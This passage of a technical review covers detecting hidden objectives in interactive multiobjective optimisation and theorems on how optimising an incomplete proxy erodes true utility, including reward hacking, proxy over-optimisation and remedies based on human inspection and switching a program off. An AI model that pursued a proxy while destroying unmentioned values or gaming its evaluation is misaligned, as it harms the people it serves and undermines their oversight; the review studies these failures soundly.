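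However, the choice of utility function determines how hard the test is. BCEMOA's first tests used linear utility functions, which its model could represent exactly. *ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a language-model interface for optimisation, tests its method with a linear utility function and a curved one that penalises the squared distance from an ideal solution. Both functions depend only on the objectives that the method optimises, so the simulated decision maker's preferences never depend on anything missing from the search.

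The 2015 omission test has the opposite problem. No algorithm can pass it by learning, because the answers do not reflect the missing objective and the algorithm does not measure it. López-Ibáñez and Knowles describe BCEMOA as very sensitive to omission, but any other algorithm would have lacked the same information. The test is better evidence of the harm done by a wrong list of objectives than of any weakness particular to BCEMOA.

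The simulation may also exaggerate how much omitting an objective harms the results for real people. The machine decision maker ignores the omitted objective in every round, and the researchers use its true utility only to score the final solution. A catering manager who saw the same four main courses in every menu might remember variety in the second round and complain. López-Ibáñez and Knowles recognise this limit and leave open how to simulate people who learn or whose preferences change during the search. On the other hand, their decision maker has simple linear preferences and usually omits the less important objectives. A real person might forget an important one, as some of the business students did.

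*Machine Learning-Based Decision-Maker For Benchmarking Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Procedures* (Yadav and Deb, 2026) uses a machine-learning model as the decision maker that answers the questions. *Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Following Stochastic Machine Learning-Based Decision-Makers* (Yadav and Deb, 2026) adds randomness, so the same question can get different answers, and covers four benchmark problems and four engineering problems. A flexible learned model can have preferences that no simple formula describes, which makes it less likely that an algorithm does well only because its own preference model has the same form as the decision maker's.

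More realistic answers from a learned decision maker are not enough to test for omission if they depend only on the objectives that the algorithm optimises. A researcher could give the decision maker an extra objective, hide it from the algorithm, and include it when scoring the final solution. Unlike those of the machine decision maker of 2015, its answers would then depend on the hidden objective, so an algorithm would have a chance of detecting it.

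## Finding the objectives a search has left out

A decision maker's answers can reveal an objective that the search is not optimising. For example, only variety explained the catering manager's preference for menu C over menu B. A program that recorded each menu's variety could find this explanation even if it had never optimised variety. BCEMOA-HD, a version of BCEMOA that Shavarani and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for such explanations after every round of questions and changes its list of objectives accordingly.

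### Active, relevant, hidden and irrelevant objectives

The method starts from a set $F$ of potential objectives, which are all those the program can measure. The active objectives, $\hat F$, are the ones the search is currently optimising. The relevant objectives, $F_{DM}$, are the ones in the decision maker's true utility function. Both are subsets of $F$, and two more definitions follow from them:

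$$\text{hidden} = F_{DM} \setminus \hat F, \qquad \text{irrelevant} = F \setminus F_{DM},$$

where $A \setminus B$ means the members of $A$ that are not in $B$.

Suppose the program can measure cost, nutrition, variety, preparation time and the distance the food travels. The manager cares about the first three, but the search optimises cost, nutrition and preparation time. Variety is hidden, and preparation time and distance are irrelevant. Of the two irrelevant objectives, only preparation time wastes effort, because the search does not optimise distance.

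Whether an objective is relevant depends on the person. A redundant objective, by contrast, is one the program can drop without changing the Pareto front. Redundancy depends only on the problem, so earlier methods for reducing the number of objectives could look for it without asking anyone.

### How the program tests each objective

BCEMOA-HD adds a detection step to the usual loop:

1. The search runs on the active objectives alone.
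2. The program selects five solutions, measures every potential objective for them and shows the decision maker all the values.
3. The decision maker ranks the five.
4. For each potential objective, the program calculates the correlation between the objective's values and the ranks, using all the rankings collected so far.
5. It activates the objectives with the strongest evidence and deactivates the rest.
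6. It measures any newly active objectives for the whole population, refits the learned preference model using only the active objectives, and resumes the search.

One variant keeps the number of active objectives fixed, so an objective can enter only by replacing another. The other starts with every potential objective active, then keeps those with a p-value below a threshold $\tau$, or the best two if fewer than two pass. The p-value is the probability that an objective unconnected with the ranks would show, by chance, a correlation at least as strong as the one observed.

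With 20 potential objectives and six rounds of five solutions, the test needs 600 measurements, whereas a search that optimised all 20 objectives throughout would need about a million.

### How much five rankings can show

For $n$ ranked solutions and a correlation of $\rho$, the test uses the statistic

$$F = \frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}\,(n-2).$$

$F$ here is a number, unrelated to the set above. Suppose the manager ranks five menus that have, from best to worst, 8, 9, 6, 7 and 5 different main courses. The correlation between the number of courses and the rank is −0.8, which is negative because the best menu has rank 1. $F$ is then 0.64 ÷ 0.36 × 3 = 5.33, and the p-value is about 0.10. One round is therefore weak evidence, even though her ranking closely follows the number of courses. If 18 of 20 potential objectives were irrelevant, about two of those 18 would do as well by chance.

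The preprint by Shavarani and colleagues omits the squares from the formula. In this example that would give $F = -1.33$, but $F$ cannot be negative. Their code uses scikit-learn, a standard software library whose version of the test includes the squares, so the misprint probably did not affect their results.

A second round with the same correlation would lower the p-value to about 0.005. The number of answers the program needs depends mainly on how many objectives matter to the person. If $k$ uncorrelated objectives matter equally, each has a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ with utility.

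| Equally important objectives | Correlation of each with utility | Ranked solutions for that correlation to give p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 20 |
| 14 | 0.27 | 55 |

With these numbers of solutions, the test would still miss each objective about half the time, because the correlation in a sample is often lower than the true one. Six rounds of five produce only 30 ranked solutions, and the business students described above considered about 14 objectives relevant.

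### What the experiments found

Shavarani and colleagues tested the method on simulated decision makers who cared about exactly two of 4, 10 or 20 potential objectives. They used three of the DTLZ problems and a family called ρMNK landscapes. In these, each solution is a string of zeros and ones, and the researchers can adjust how rugged the landscape is and how strongly the objectives correlate. They counted 99 problems in all, treating different numbers of question rounds as separate problems. They combined each with four utility functions and ran every combination 40 times in each of three modes:

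- The ideal mode used the true utility function and optimised only the relevant objectives.
- The learning mode was ordinary BCEMOA, with a fixed list of objectives.
- The detection mode was BCEMOA-HD.

| Problem | Fixed number of active objectives | All objectives active at the start |
|---|---|---|
| DTLZ1 | Close to ideal with 10 potential objectives, except for one utility function; almost no gain with 4 or 20 | As good as ideal with 10 or 20 |
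| DTLZ2 | Gains with 10 or 20, for two of the four utility functions | As good as ideal with 10 or 20 |
| DTLZ7 | Slight gains | Gains with 10 or 20, but short of ideal |
| ρMNK | No significant gain | No significant gain |

The better results are in the last column, where no objectives are hidden at the start, and those gains come from dropping irrelevant objectives. Only the variant with a fixed number of objectives had to find one missing from its initial list, and its gains were less consistent. The published version of the study, Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Allmendinger (2024), *Detecting Hidden and Irrelevant Objectives in Interactive Multiobjective Optimization*, concludes that detection maintained the utility of the best solution and often improved it.

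On the ρMNK problems with ten potential objectives, the program usually identified the two relevant ones after a single round, yet its final solutions were no better than those of ordinary BCEMOA. The paper gives no explanation for this. On a rugged landscape, the difficulty of finding good solutions may limit the result more than the choice of objectives does.

The tests also favoured the method because the decision maker always cared about exactly two objectives, the fewest the program can keep. A lower threshold gave better results on the DTLZ problems, but if the decision maker had cared about six objectives, a low threshold could have removed four of them.

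Detection saved a lot of computation. In one case with 20 potential objectives, ordinary BCEMOA made 600,000 measurements after the first round of questions, only 10% of them on relevant objectives. BCEMOA-HD made 45,000, with 67% on relevant objectives. The 45,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The search creates 30,000 solutions after the first round, so measuring at least two objectives for each would take at least 60,000 measurements. The general saving is also reported as up to 80%, which is less than this case implies. Both versions make about 400,000 measurements before the first round, so the saving over the whole run is a little over half.

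### How a relevant objective gets dropped

By the sixth round on the ρMNK problems, the program had reactivated nearly all the irrelevant objectives, though less often than the relevant ones. Shavarani and colleagues attributed this to the search bringing objectives close to their best values. The solutions shown to the person then all have nearly the same value for such an objective, so it no longer correlates with the ranks the person gives them, and the program replaces it.

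In the menu example, suppose the search activates variety after the first round and soon finds many menus with nine main courses. In the second round, the manager ranks five of these menus by cost and nutrition. The correlation between variety and rank weakens from −0.8 in the first round to −0.4 over both rounds, and the p-value rises from 0.10 to 0.25. Because this exceeds the threshold of 0.2, the program drops variety, although the manager cares about it as much as before. The search can then return to repetitive menus.

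To reduce this risk, BCEMOA-HD always includes the solution that the person ranked first in the previous round, which here is the menu with eight main courses. If the manager now ranks it last, behind four menus with nine, the p-value is 0.13 and variety stays. However, an irrelevant objective on which only the old menu differed would gain the same support from this round. The late reactivation of irrelevant objectives occurred despite this precaution.

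An objective can also lose its correlation with the ranking while its values still vary. In the earlier quarter-circle example, the best solution for someone with equal weights is (0.707, 0.707). Suppose this person ranks five solutions with $f_1$ values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.707, 0.8 and 0.866. The middle one comes first, its two neighbours tie for second and the outer two tie for last. The correlation with the ranks is −0.07 for both $f_1$ and $f_2$, with a p-value of about 0.91. The two objectives together completely determine the ranking, but almost any irrelevant objective would come closer to passing the test. This problem arises when the program has succeeded in finding solutions around the best compromise.

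### When preferences change

BCEMOA-HD assumes that the person's preferences stay the same throughout. The 2024 follow-up by Shavarani and colleagues on preference drift simulates people who change their minds. The simulation pairs each relevant objective with an irrelevant one and blends them using the formula given earlier for mixed objectives. At $\gamma = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\gamma = 1$ the two objectives swap roles. The change happens once, in the third of nine rounds, and the program receives no notice of it.

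After each round, the program tests the latest five rankings separately. If an inactive objective appears relevant, the program treats this as a change in preferences and updates its list. The researchers compared three ways of handling the older answers: keeping them all, discarding them after every round, and discarding them only when the program detected a change. Discarding them after every round gave the worst results at all levels of drift. Discarding them only after a detected change worked best as the drift became more severe.

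Five rankings are too few to detect a change reliably. If eight irrelevant objectives are inactive and vary independently, a threshold of 0.2 gives an 83% chance that at least one of them appears relevant in a given round. The program would then discard useful answers for no reason.

Even when an inactive objective is relevant, how the program should treat the earlier rankings depends on why the objective was inactive. If the manager has only just started to care about variety, or has only just remembered it, her earlier rankings are misleading and the program should discard them. If she cared all along but the search wasn't optimising variety, they are still valid. The program cannot distinguish these cases using only the latest five rankings. The older rankings could help, since variety would correlate with them only if it had influenced her from the start.

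The follow-up also tries to stop the program from dropping objectives that have stopped varying. When all the solutions in a round have the same value on an objective, the program adds random noise of 1% of that value. This clearly improved the final solutions on DTLZ7 and the ρMNK problems but made little difference on DTLZ1 and DTLZ2. The follow-up explains that values on those two problems approach zero, so 1% of them is negligible.

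That explanation does not fit the correlation test well, because a correlation does not depend on the size of the noise, unless that size is exactly zero. The noise is also unrelated to what the person wants, so it gives a constant objective a random correlation, and the objective is equally likely to pass whether or not it is relevant. A more direct safeguard would be to leave an objective's status unchanged in any round where the objective does not vary, since that round provides no evidence about its relevance.

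Averaged over all the experiments, the final solution scored 0.871 without detection. The correlation test raised this to 0.883 with a fixed number of objectives and 0.893 when all of them started active. A version with direct access to the true utility scored 0.891. The paper attributes the slightly higher score of 0.893 to wider exploration. By the fourth round, the program typically had four active objectives, including both relevant ones.

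### What the test can miss

The program can activate only what is on its list of potential objectives. If variety is not on the list, the test will favour listed objectives that correlate with it. For example, if varied menus need more suppliers and the number of suppliers is on the list, the program may activate that as an objective, and the search may then add suppliers without adding any variety.

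A long list makes such gaps less likely but is harder for the person to use. Quadt and colleagues limited their experiments to five objectives because, they note, people can validly compare whole solutions only up to about that number. The simulated decision makers in the BCEMOA-HD experiments had no difficulty with rows of 20 figures, but a real manager would probably look at a few columns and ignore the rest.

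If the manager ignores variety, her rankings won't reflect it, and the program will probably classify it as irrelevant. The machine decision makers of 2015 had this fault, and BCEMOA-HD could not have corrected it. Its experiments don't include the fault, because the simulated person always considers every relevant objective. The display may help a real person, though. The program keeps showing a column of main-course counts while variety is inactive. This column works like an entry on Bond and colleagues' master list, so the manager can start to use variety in a later round.

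Testing objectives one at a time also misses preferences that depend only on a combination of objectives. Suppose Bouyssou and Pirlot's diner cared only about variety across the two days. Over the four combinations of pizza and steak, neither day's meal would correlate with the diner's ranking, although the two together would determine it. The program could detect the preference only if variety were listed as a separate objective.

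Mixed objectives cause the opposite problem, because more than one candidate can pass the test. Shavarani and colleagues give the school-lunch planner's repetition score as an example of criteria merged before the search begins. A designer could add each food group's repetition to the list alongside the total. But because the total penalises repeated meat heavily, it may closely follow meat repetition. Both would then pass, so the test would not show which one the manager had in mind.

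BCEMOA-HD can also use recursive feature elimination instead of separate tests. This method fits one model of the rankings to all the objectives, removes the objective that contributes least, and repeats. It can help separate overlapping objectives, but it brought no gain over the simpler test in the paper's experiments. Five ranked solutions provide far too little data to fit a model with 20 objectives reliably.

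Finding an objective late does not recover the solutions the search has already discarded. Even when no objective is hidden, narrowing a search around learned preferences can lose the best solution. Quadt and colleagues tested three preference-guided methods, and the best solution each one found was worse than that of a standard algorithm that does not use preferences. On problems with four objectives, the shortfall was 7% for their own method and 76% and 131% for the other two.

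Their method keeps an archive of solutions from the whole Pareto front so it can respond quickly if preferences change. However, the archive covers only the front for the objectives being optimised. If variety is not one of them, the archive would reject menu C because B dominates it on cost and nutrition. To preserve varied menus, the method would have to measure variety throughout the search, and measuring every potential objective this way would give up much of the saving that detection offers.

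### Newer methods

Most recent methods that learn from comparisons assume that the list of objectives is complete. Many use Bayesian optimisation, which suits problems where each trial takes a lot of time or money. It fits a statistical model to the solutions tried so far and uses the model's predictions and uncertainty to choose the next one. Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, explicitly assume that the person's utility depends only on the objectives the program measures. Their neural networks also enforce monotonicity, meaning that improving an objective can never lower the predicted utility. *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025) likewise assumes that people always choose a dominating solution over the one it dominates.

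A hidden objective violates both assumptions, but a monotonic model at least leaves the violation visible. BCEMOA could fit the manager's preference for C over B by rewarding higher cost. A monotonic model can't do that, so her answer remains an error however long it trains. Wang and colleagues treat such errors as noise in the person's judgment, which is more likely to cause mistakes when two solutions are close in utility. A program could check this by asking similar questions again, because a hidden objective would keep producing the same contradiction, while random mistakes would vary.

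*Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues, 2026) drops a different assumption, that one utility function explains all of a person's answers. Its model allows several patterns of trade-offs, such as putting cost first in some situations and safety first in others, and it outperformed single-utility methods on artificial problems and a chemical process design. All the patterns use the same list of objectives. If that list left out variety, the model could treat the effect of variety as a change of situation. The manager might then seem to care less about cost whenever the more expensive menu was also more varied.

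Some systems give people other ways to respond. *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation* (2025) describes a system that arranges user interfaces. The paper acknowledges that some preferences may lie outside the system's objectives, so people can adjust the result by hand. This can correct one layout, but it does not add the missing objective to the model. *ParetoChat* accepts requests in ordinary language, so a manager could type that the menus are repetitive. But the system translates requests into settings for the objectives it already has, and users cannot redefine the problem.

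*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes more use of such remarks. A language model uses the person's comments to judge which of two results they would prefer. A statistical model then learns from these judgments, using the adjustable features of each solution as inputs instead of the measured objectives. For lunches, the inputs could be the dishes served each day, which determine variety even if nobody has defined it as an objective. In principle, the system could therefore learn to avoid repetition from a complaint about it. The main experiments did not test this, because the simulated people's utility depended only on results that the program already measured.

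## An incomplete proxy optimised without limit

If a program never finds the missing objective, it goes on optimising a proxy that lacks it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, the person's true utility eventually falls below any given level. Their model involves no learning; the person gives the program a fixed proxy, which it pursues for as long as it can.

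### The model and the theorem

The state of the world has $L$ attributes, all of which matter to the person. The proxy mentions only $J$ of them, where $J < L$. The model makes these assumptions:

- True utility $U$ is continuous, and more of any attribute increases it.
- Resources are limited. A state $s$ is affordable only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost function $C$ is continuous and more of any attribute increases it.
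- Each attribute has a lowest possible value, or floor.
- The proxy is continuous and increases with every attribute it mentions.
- The program moves through affordable states and eventually brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest value, or raises it without limit. The route is unknown.

If the program settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the program could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and so raise the proxy further.

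This may do little harm if the floors are tolerable. The main theorem therefore adds the condition that, for every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact, which means closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must make the state infeasible or bring its utility below $u$. Under this condition, for any incomplete proxy and any $u$, utility ends at or below $u$ if an attribute the proxy omits has a low enough floor. If the condition fails, the program can fully optimise at least one incomplete proxy without this happening.

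The proof starts with an arbitrary utility level $u$ and the set of feasible states with at least that much utility. This set is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy value in the set. From that state, the program can still raise the proxy by reducing an attribute the proxy omits and using the freed resources to increase one it includes. The proxy's highest value over all feasible states therefore lies outside the set, and a program that gets close enough to that value must end up with utility below $u$.

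### A budget of ten

To illustrate the theorem, suppose that a person has ten units of a resource to divide between $a$ and $b$, and that

$$U = \ln a + \ln b, \qquad a + b = 10.$$

The proxy rewards only $a$. The table shows what happens as the program shifts resources from $b$ to $a$, with two other utility functions for comparison.

| $(a, b)$ | $\ln a + \ln b$ | $\sqrt a + \sqrt b$ | $ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|
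| (5, 5) | 3.22 | 4.47 | 25 |
| (9, 1) | 2.20 | 4.00 | 9 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | −0.01 | 3.46 | 0.99 |
| (9.999, 0.001) | −4.61 | 3.19 | 0.01 |
| Approaching (10, 0) | falls without bound | 3.16 | 0 |

With logarithmic utility, every tenfold cut in $b$ eventually lowers utility by about 2.3 units. The proxy barely improves, because $a$ can rise by only 1% after it reaches 9.9.

The theorem assumes that utility is defined for all real numbers, but negative numbers have no logarithm. If we instead measure the attributes as $x = \ln a$ and $y = \ln b$, utility becomes $x + y$ and the resource limit becomes $e^x + e^y \le 10$, which fits the model exactly. The proof is also easy to follow here. Among divisions with a utility of at least zero, the largest possible $a$ is 9.899, so utility turns negative when a program that keeps increasing $a$ passes that point.

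### Why the loss has no limit

Utility falls without bound because the logarithm has no lower limit, $b$ can get arbitrarily close to zero, and every reduction in $b$ allows more $a$. If any of these conditions fails, the loss can be finite.

In the square-root column, the total loss is 29%, even though the marginal value of $b$ grows without limit as $b$ approaches zero. Rising marginal value alone does not make the loss unbounded. This is the quarter-circle problem again, with $f_1 = \sqrt{a/10}$ and $f_2 = \sqrt{b/10}$.

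The proxy leads towards the same worst outcome under both utility functions, but the loss in the last column is unlimited under $\ln a + \ln b$ and 25 under $ab$. Comparisons between divisions cannot tell the two functions apart, because both rank all divisions in the same order. Only choices between gambles could distinguish them. Someone with the logarithmic utility would refuse a one-in-a-million risk of being left with a small enough amount of $b$, whereas someone with the product utility might accept it.

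In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though an incomplete proxy can do serious harm under those functions too. The condition therefore excludes the 0-to-1 utility scales that experimenters use in interactive optimisation.

He also objects that the theorem does not show that the person ends up worse off than at the start, because the floors may be too high. In his example, the person wants to maximise $x + y$, with $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ and neither attribute below zero. This is the logarithmic problem with a budget of 20 and a floor of 1 on each share. Optimising $x$ alone gives a utility of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but a small gain for someone who started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4.

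Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute the proxy omits starts above its floor, and that every available state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. When this condition holds, a program that settles on the proxy's best state leaves the person worse off than at the start. The condition depends only on how the person ranks states, so it also applies to bounded utilities.

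Suppose the catering manager currently serves menu C, which has a utility of 48, and the program ignores variety. If the program reduces variety to its minimum, one main course served ten times, variety contributes 2 points to her utility. The new menu would then need 46 points from nutrition and cost to match menu C. Of the four menus, A scores highest on those two objectives combined, with 37. Removing all the variety will therefore leave her worse off unless the program can find a menu that scores at least nine points more than A on nutrition and cost.

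A designer can also set minimum requirements. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes replacing a single proxy with a family of proxies, each with its own limit on acceptable losses. The paper is about machine learning, but the same arithmetic applies to a budget. If $b$ must be at least 2, the program stops at (8, 2), where the logarithmic utility is 2.77. The designer has to know about $b$ to set this requirement, but does not need to know its exact weight.

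### Whether real attributes compete

A program sacrifices an attribute the proxy omits because doing so frees resources for the attributes the proxy includes. School lunches show some competition of this kind between low cost and nutrition. Stern and colleagues' cheapest menu was less nutritious than the existing ones, although the federal standards limited the loss.

Attributes can also support each other. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. The theorem still applies to complements, because it assumes only that increasing any attribute always requires some resources. If reducing $b$ saves any resources, a program that optimises only $a$ will reduce it.

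The outcome is different if some amount of $b$ leaves more resources for $a$. For example, a little variety might reduce how much food children leave on their plates. Suppose the resource limit is $a + (b-2)^2 \le 10$, so that cutting $b$ below 2 wastes resources. A program that maximises $a$ then stops at $(a, b) = (10, 2)$, with a logarithmic utility of 3.00, compared with a maximum of 3.31.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16. Utility can rise to 20, with all four at 5, before falling to 14.1, with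 revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the others at zero. It falls no further because pushing the others below zero would increase their squares and leave less room for revenue and engagement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as meeting the theorem's conditions, but the cost function does not always increase with each attribute, and the loss is bounded.

### Whether harm starts at once

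The starting point largely determines whether the person benefits at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

which is roughly the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. In the budget example, the sensitivities are $1/a$ and $1/b$. Moving a little of the resource from $b$ to $a$ helps the person only while $a$ is smaller than $b$.

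From (2, 8), utility rises from 2.77 to its peak of 3.22 at (5, 5), then falls back to 2.77 at (8, 2). From (5, 5), any movement lowers utility. A program that starts at (2, 2), with six units unspent, could raise $a$ to 8 before it had to reduce $b$. But the model does not specify the route, so the program might cut $b$ first, and the early gain is not guaranteed.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, if a method controls the strength of optimisation with a single setting, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as that setting increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists the four possible patterns: steady improvement, immediate decline, improvement followed by decline, and decline followed by improvement. An imperfect proxy may do no harm if, for example, it differs from the true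 reward only by a constant, because it still ranks everything correctly.

Where the theorem applies, a rise followed by a fall is a reliable signal to stop, because a second rise is impossible. An initial fall is harder to interpret because an improvement might still follow.

### Proxies that mention everything

Listing every attribute does not remove the danger if the proxy trades them off at the wrong rate. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied proxies that increase with every attribute the person cares about. They proved that when the available states are bounded, one of these proxies can push utility down to a level $\eta$ or below exactly when some point on the Pareto front has a utility that low. (The front here includes any limiting points that the available states approach.)

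In the budget example, a program that maximises $0.99\ln a + 0.01\ln b$ chooses (9.9, 0.1). It ends with almost the same utility as a program that omits $b$ and has a floor of 0.1. A mixed objective with a badly chosen rate of exchange can therefore do as much harm as an omission. Including all the attributes at least guarantees that the program moves towards the Pareto front.

Cross and colleagues also considered proxies that agree closely with true utility on almost all states. For any required level of agreement, however strict, there is a proxy that meets it and still leads to the worst state. They construct one by adding a very narrow spike to the true utility function at that state, making it the proxy's highest point. A random sample would almost certainly miss the spike, but a powerful optimiser would find it. The theorem shows only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues describe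 the spike as unnatural and do not estimate how often training would produce one.

A proxy can also fail because it rewards something the true objective does not. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy matches the true reward except for a small added reward for reaching an intermediate step. The real goal gives twenty times as much reward, but reaching it commits the program to a long period with little reward, so the program gets more proxy reward on average by staying at the intermediate step permanently. Lists of objectives that include means as well as ends, like those that language models wrote for Simon and Siebert, carry this risk if an optimiser rewards every item.

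Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, avoid the problem of unbounded utility by limiting rewards to between −1 and 1. They call a result catastrophic if its expected reward falls below a safety threshold, which is no higher than what the designer could expect from acting without any information. They then ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe when a highly capable program optimises it. The minimum, in bits, is

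$$\frac{D}{p},$$

where $p$ is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable program could bring about any one particular outcome. $D$ measures the gap between the threshold and the reward from optimising an arbitrary objective. If the threshold is 0.5 and the arbitrary objective yields 0.01 (after an allowance for variation), $D$ is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

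This calculation assumes that the reward for one outcome provides no information about the reward for any other. That is far from true of menus, because a manager's choice between two menus reveals something about how she values variety in all of them. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, but still assume the groups are independent. Their result is therefore more worrying for programs that can produce radically unfamiliar outcomes than for a search over a known set of dishes.

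They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, a proxy can contain arbitrarily little information and still improve on acting without information, provided the program optimises it gently enough.

### The analogy with incomplete contracts

The idea that an incomplete objective distorts behaviour is much older in economics. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts leave gaps because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some things that matter. Designers of reward functions face similar limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard misspecified rewards as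 routine and largely unavoidable.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. A fixed salary can then work better. This suggests that rewarding an optimiser strongly for an easily measured objective can be worse than rewarding it weakly when another important objective is missing.

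*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls the 2018 paper mostly conceptual. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) turn the comparison with multi-task jobs into a theorem about AI systems. In their model, a system divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The system responds to the evaluation with weight $\lambda$ and to the designer's true objective with weight $1-\lambda$. The unmeasured aspects never get more effort than they should, and the designer always loses something.

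However, the loss may be small. We can apply their weighting to the budget example, with equal weights in the true objective and a reward of the same size for $a$. (Quality starts at zero in their own model, unlike in the logarithmic one used here.) At $\lambda = 0.5$, the system chooses (6.67, 3.33), with a utility of 3.10. At $\lambda = 0.99$, it chooses (9.90, 0.10), with a utility of −0.02. The loss stays finite as long as the system gives $b$ some weight.

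Wang and Huang argue that the harm grows without bound as systems gain more tools, because the number of ways tools can interact grows faster than the evaluation can cover. They prove that the share of quality covered by the evaluation approaches zero. They then assume that distortion increases as coverage falls, which their main theorem does not show.

The analogy with contracts also has a limit. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, because law and custom add an implied duty not to break things. A robot with the same reward has no such duty and may knock the vase over. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, nothing fills the gaps in the proxy, so the person has to protect the missing attributes another way.

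### Keeping unmentioned attributes unchanged

One remedy is to forbid the program from changing any attribute the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set the proxy equal to true utility with the omitted attributes held at their current values, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

In the budget example, a program that starts at (2, 3) can spend the five unused units on $a$ and reach (7, 3). Utility rises from 1.79 to 3.04, short of the maximum of 3.22. From (2, 8), it can do nothing, because every unit is in use and it cannot take any from $b$.

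The remedy works only if the proxy is correct for the mentioned attributes and the program can keep all the others constant. The second condition is hard to meet because the designer may not know what the other attributes are. Some researchers instead penalise any large change to the world, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that this can be the wrong rule. For example, if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, delivering them matters more than protecting the vase.

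### Updating the proxy

The other remedy is for the person to inspect the state at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the program off.

Inspection alone guarantees nothing, because the program could destroy a huge amount of $b$ for a tiny increase in $a$ before the first inspection. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient program, which reduces unmentioned attributes only as far as needed to improve the mentioned ones. They also assume that utility and cost are smooth, that utility has no increasing returns and that costs do not rise more slowly as attributes increase.

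The person should then put the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities into the proxy. Near the current state, any improvement in this proxy also improves true utility. This is guaranteed only within a certain distance of that state, so the program must move less than that distance between updates.

Suppose the program moves one unit a week from $b$ to $a$. The table shows how long the person can wait before utility falls back to its level at the last inspection.

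| State at the last inspection | Sensitivity of $a$ | Sensitivity of $b$ | Time until the gain has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 8) | 0.50 | 0.13 | 6 weeks |
| (4, 6) | 0.25 | 0.17 | 2 weeks |
| (4.9, 5.1) | 0.204 | 0.196 | 1.4 days |

Inspections must become more frequent as the program approaches the best solution, unless it slows down. A faster program also needs more frequent inspections.

With more attributes, this method can stall. Suppose that $U = \ln a + \ln b + \ln c$, the budget is 14 and the current state is (2, 2, 10). Utility is then 3.69, below the maximum of 4.62, and $a$ and $b$ tie for the highest sensitivity. If the proxy can include only one attribute, a program that rewards $a$ might take resources from $b$ instead of $c$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

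Combining the two remedies solves this. At each update, the proxy includes the most and least sensitive attributes, and the program keeps the rest unchanged. Here it could first trade $c$ for $a$ to reach (6, 2, 6), then $a$ for $b$ to reach (4, 4, 6), and so on towards equal shares. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best solution, but it has the requirements of both remedies.

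This is a theoretical argument for interactive optimisation. The person only has to judge which attributes matter most at the current state, rather than write down a complete utility function. Comparisons between similar solutions can reveal these local trade-offs. But the person must notice when an attribute outside the proxy has become more important than one inside it. If the catering manager never thinks about variety when she inspects the menus, she will approve each update even as variety disappears.

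Neth objects that finding the sensitivities requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, and that people use proxies because they often cannot do this. He suggests instead that they stop optimising when utility starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. This rule requires them to know only whether utility is rising or falling, but it does not guarantee the best solution, or even an improvement, because utility may fall from the start.

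Delays weaken it further. If the program starts at (2, 8) and moves one unit a week, utility begins to fall after three weeks. If the person notices two weeks late, the program has reached (7, 3), where utility is 3.04. If four weeks late, it is at (9, 1), where utility is 2.20. The person may also blame the proxy for a decline that has another cause, or miss the harm it does because something else is improving. Whichever rule the person follows, the program must allow them to change its objective or switch it off.

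## Robots corrected by people whose criteria they cannot represent

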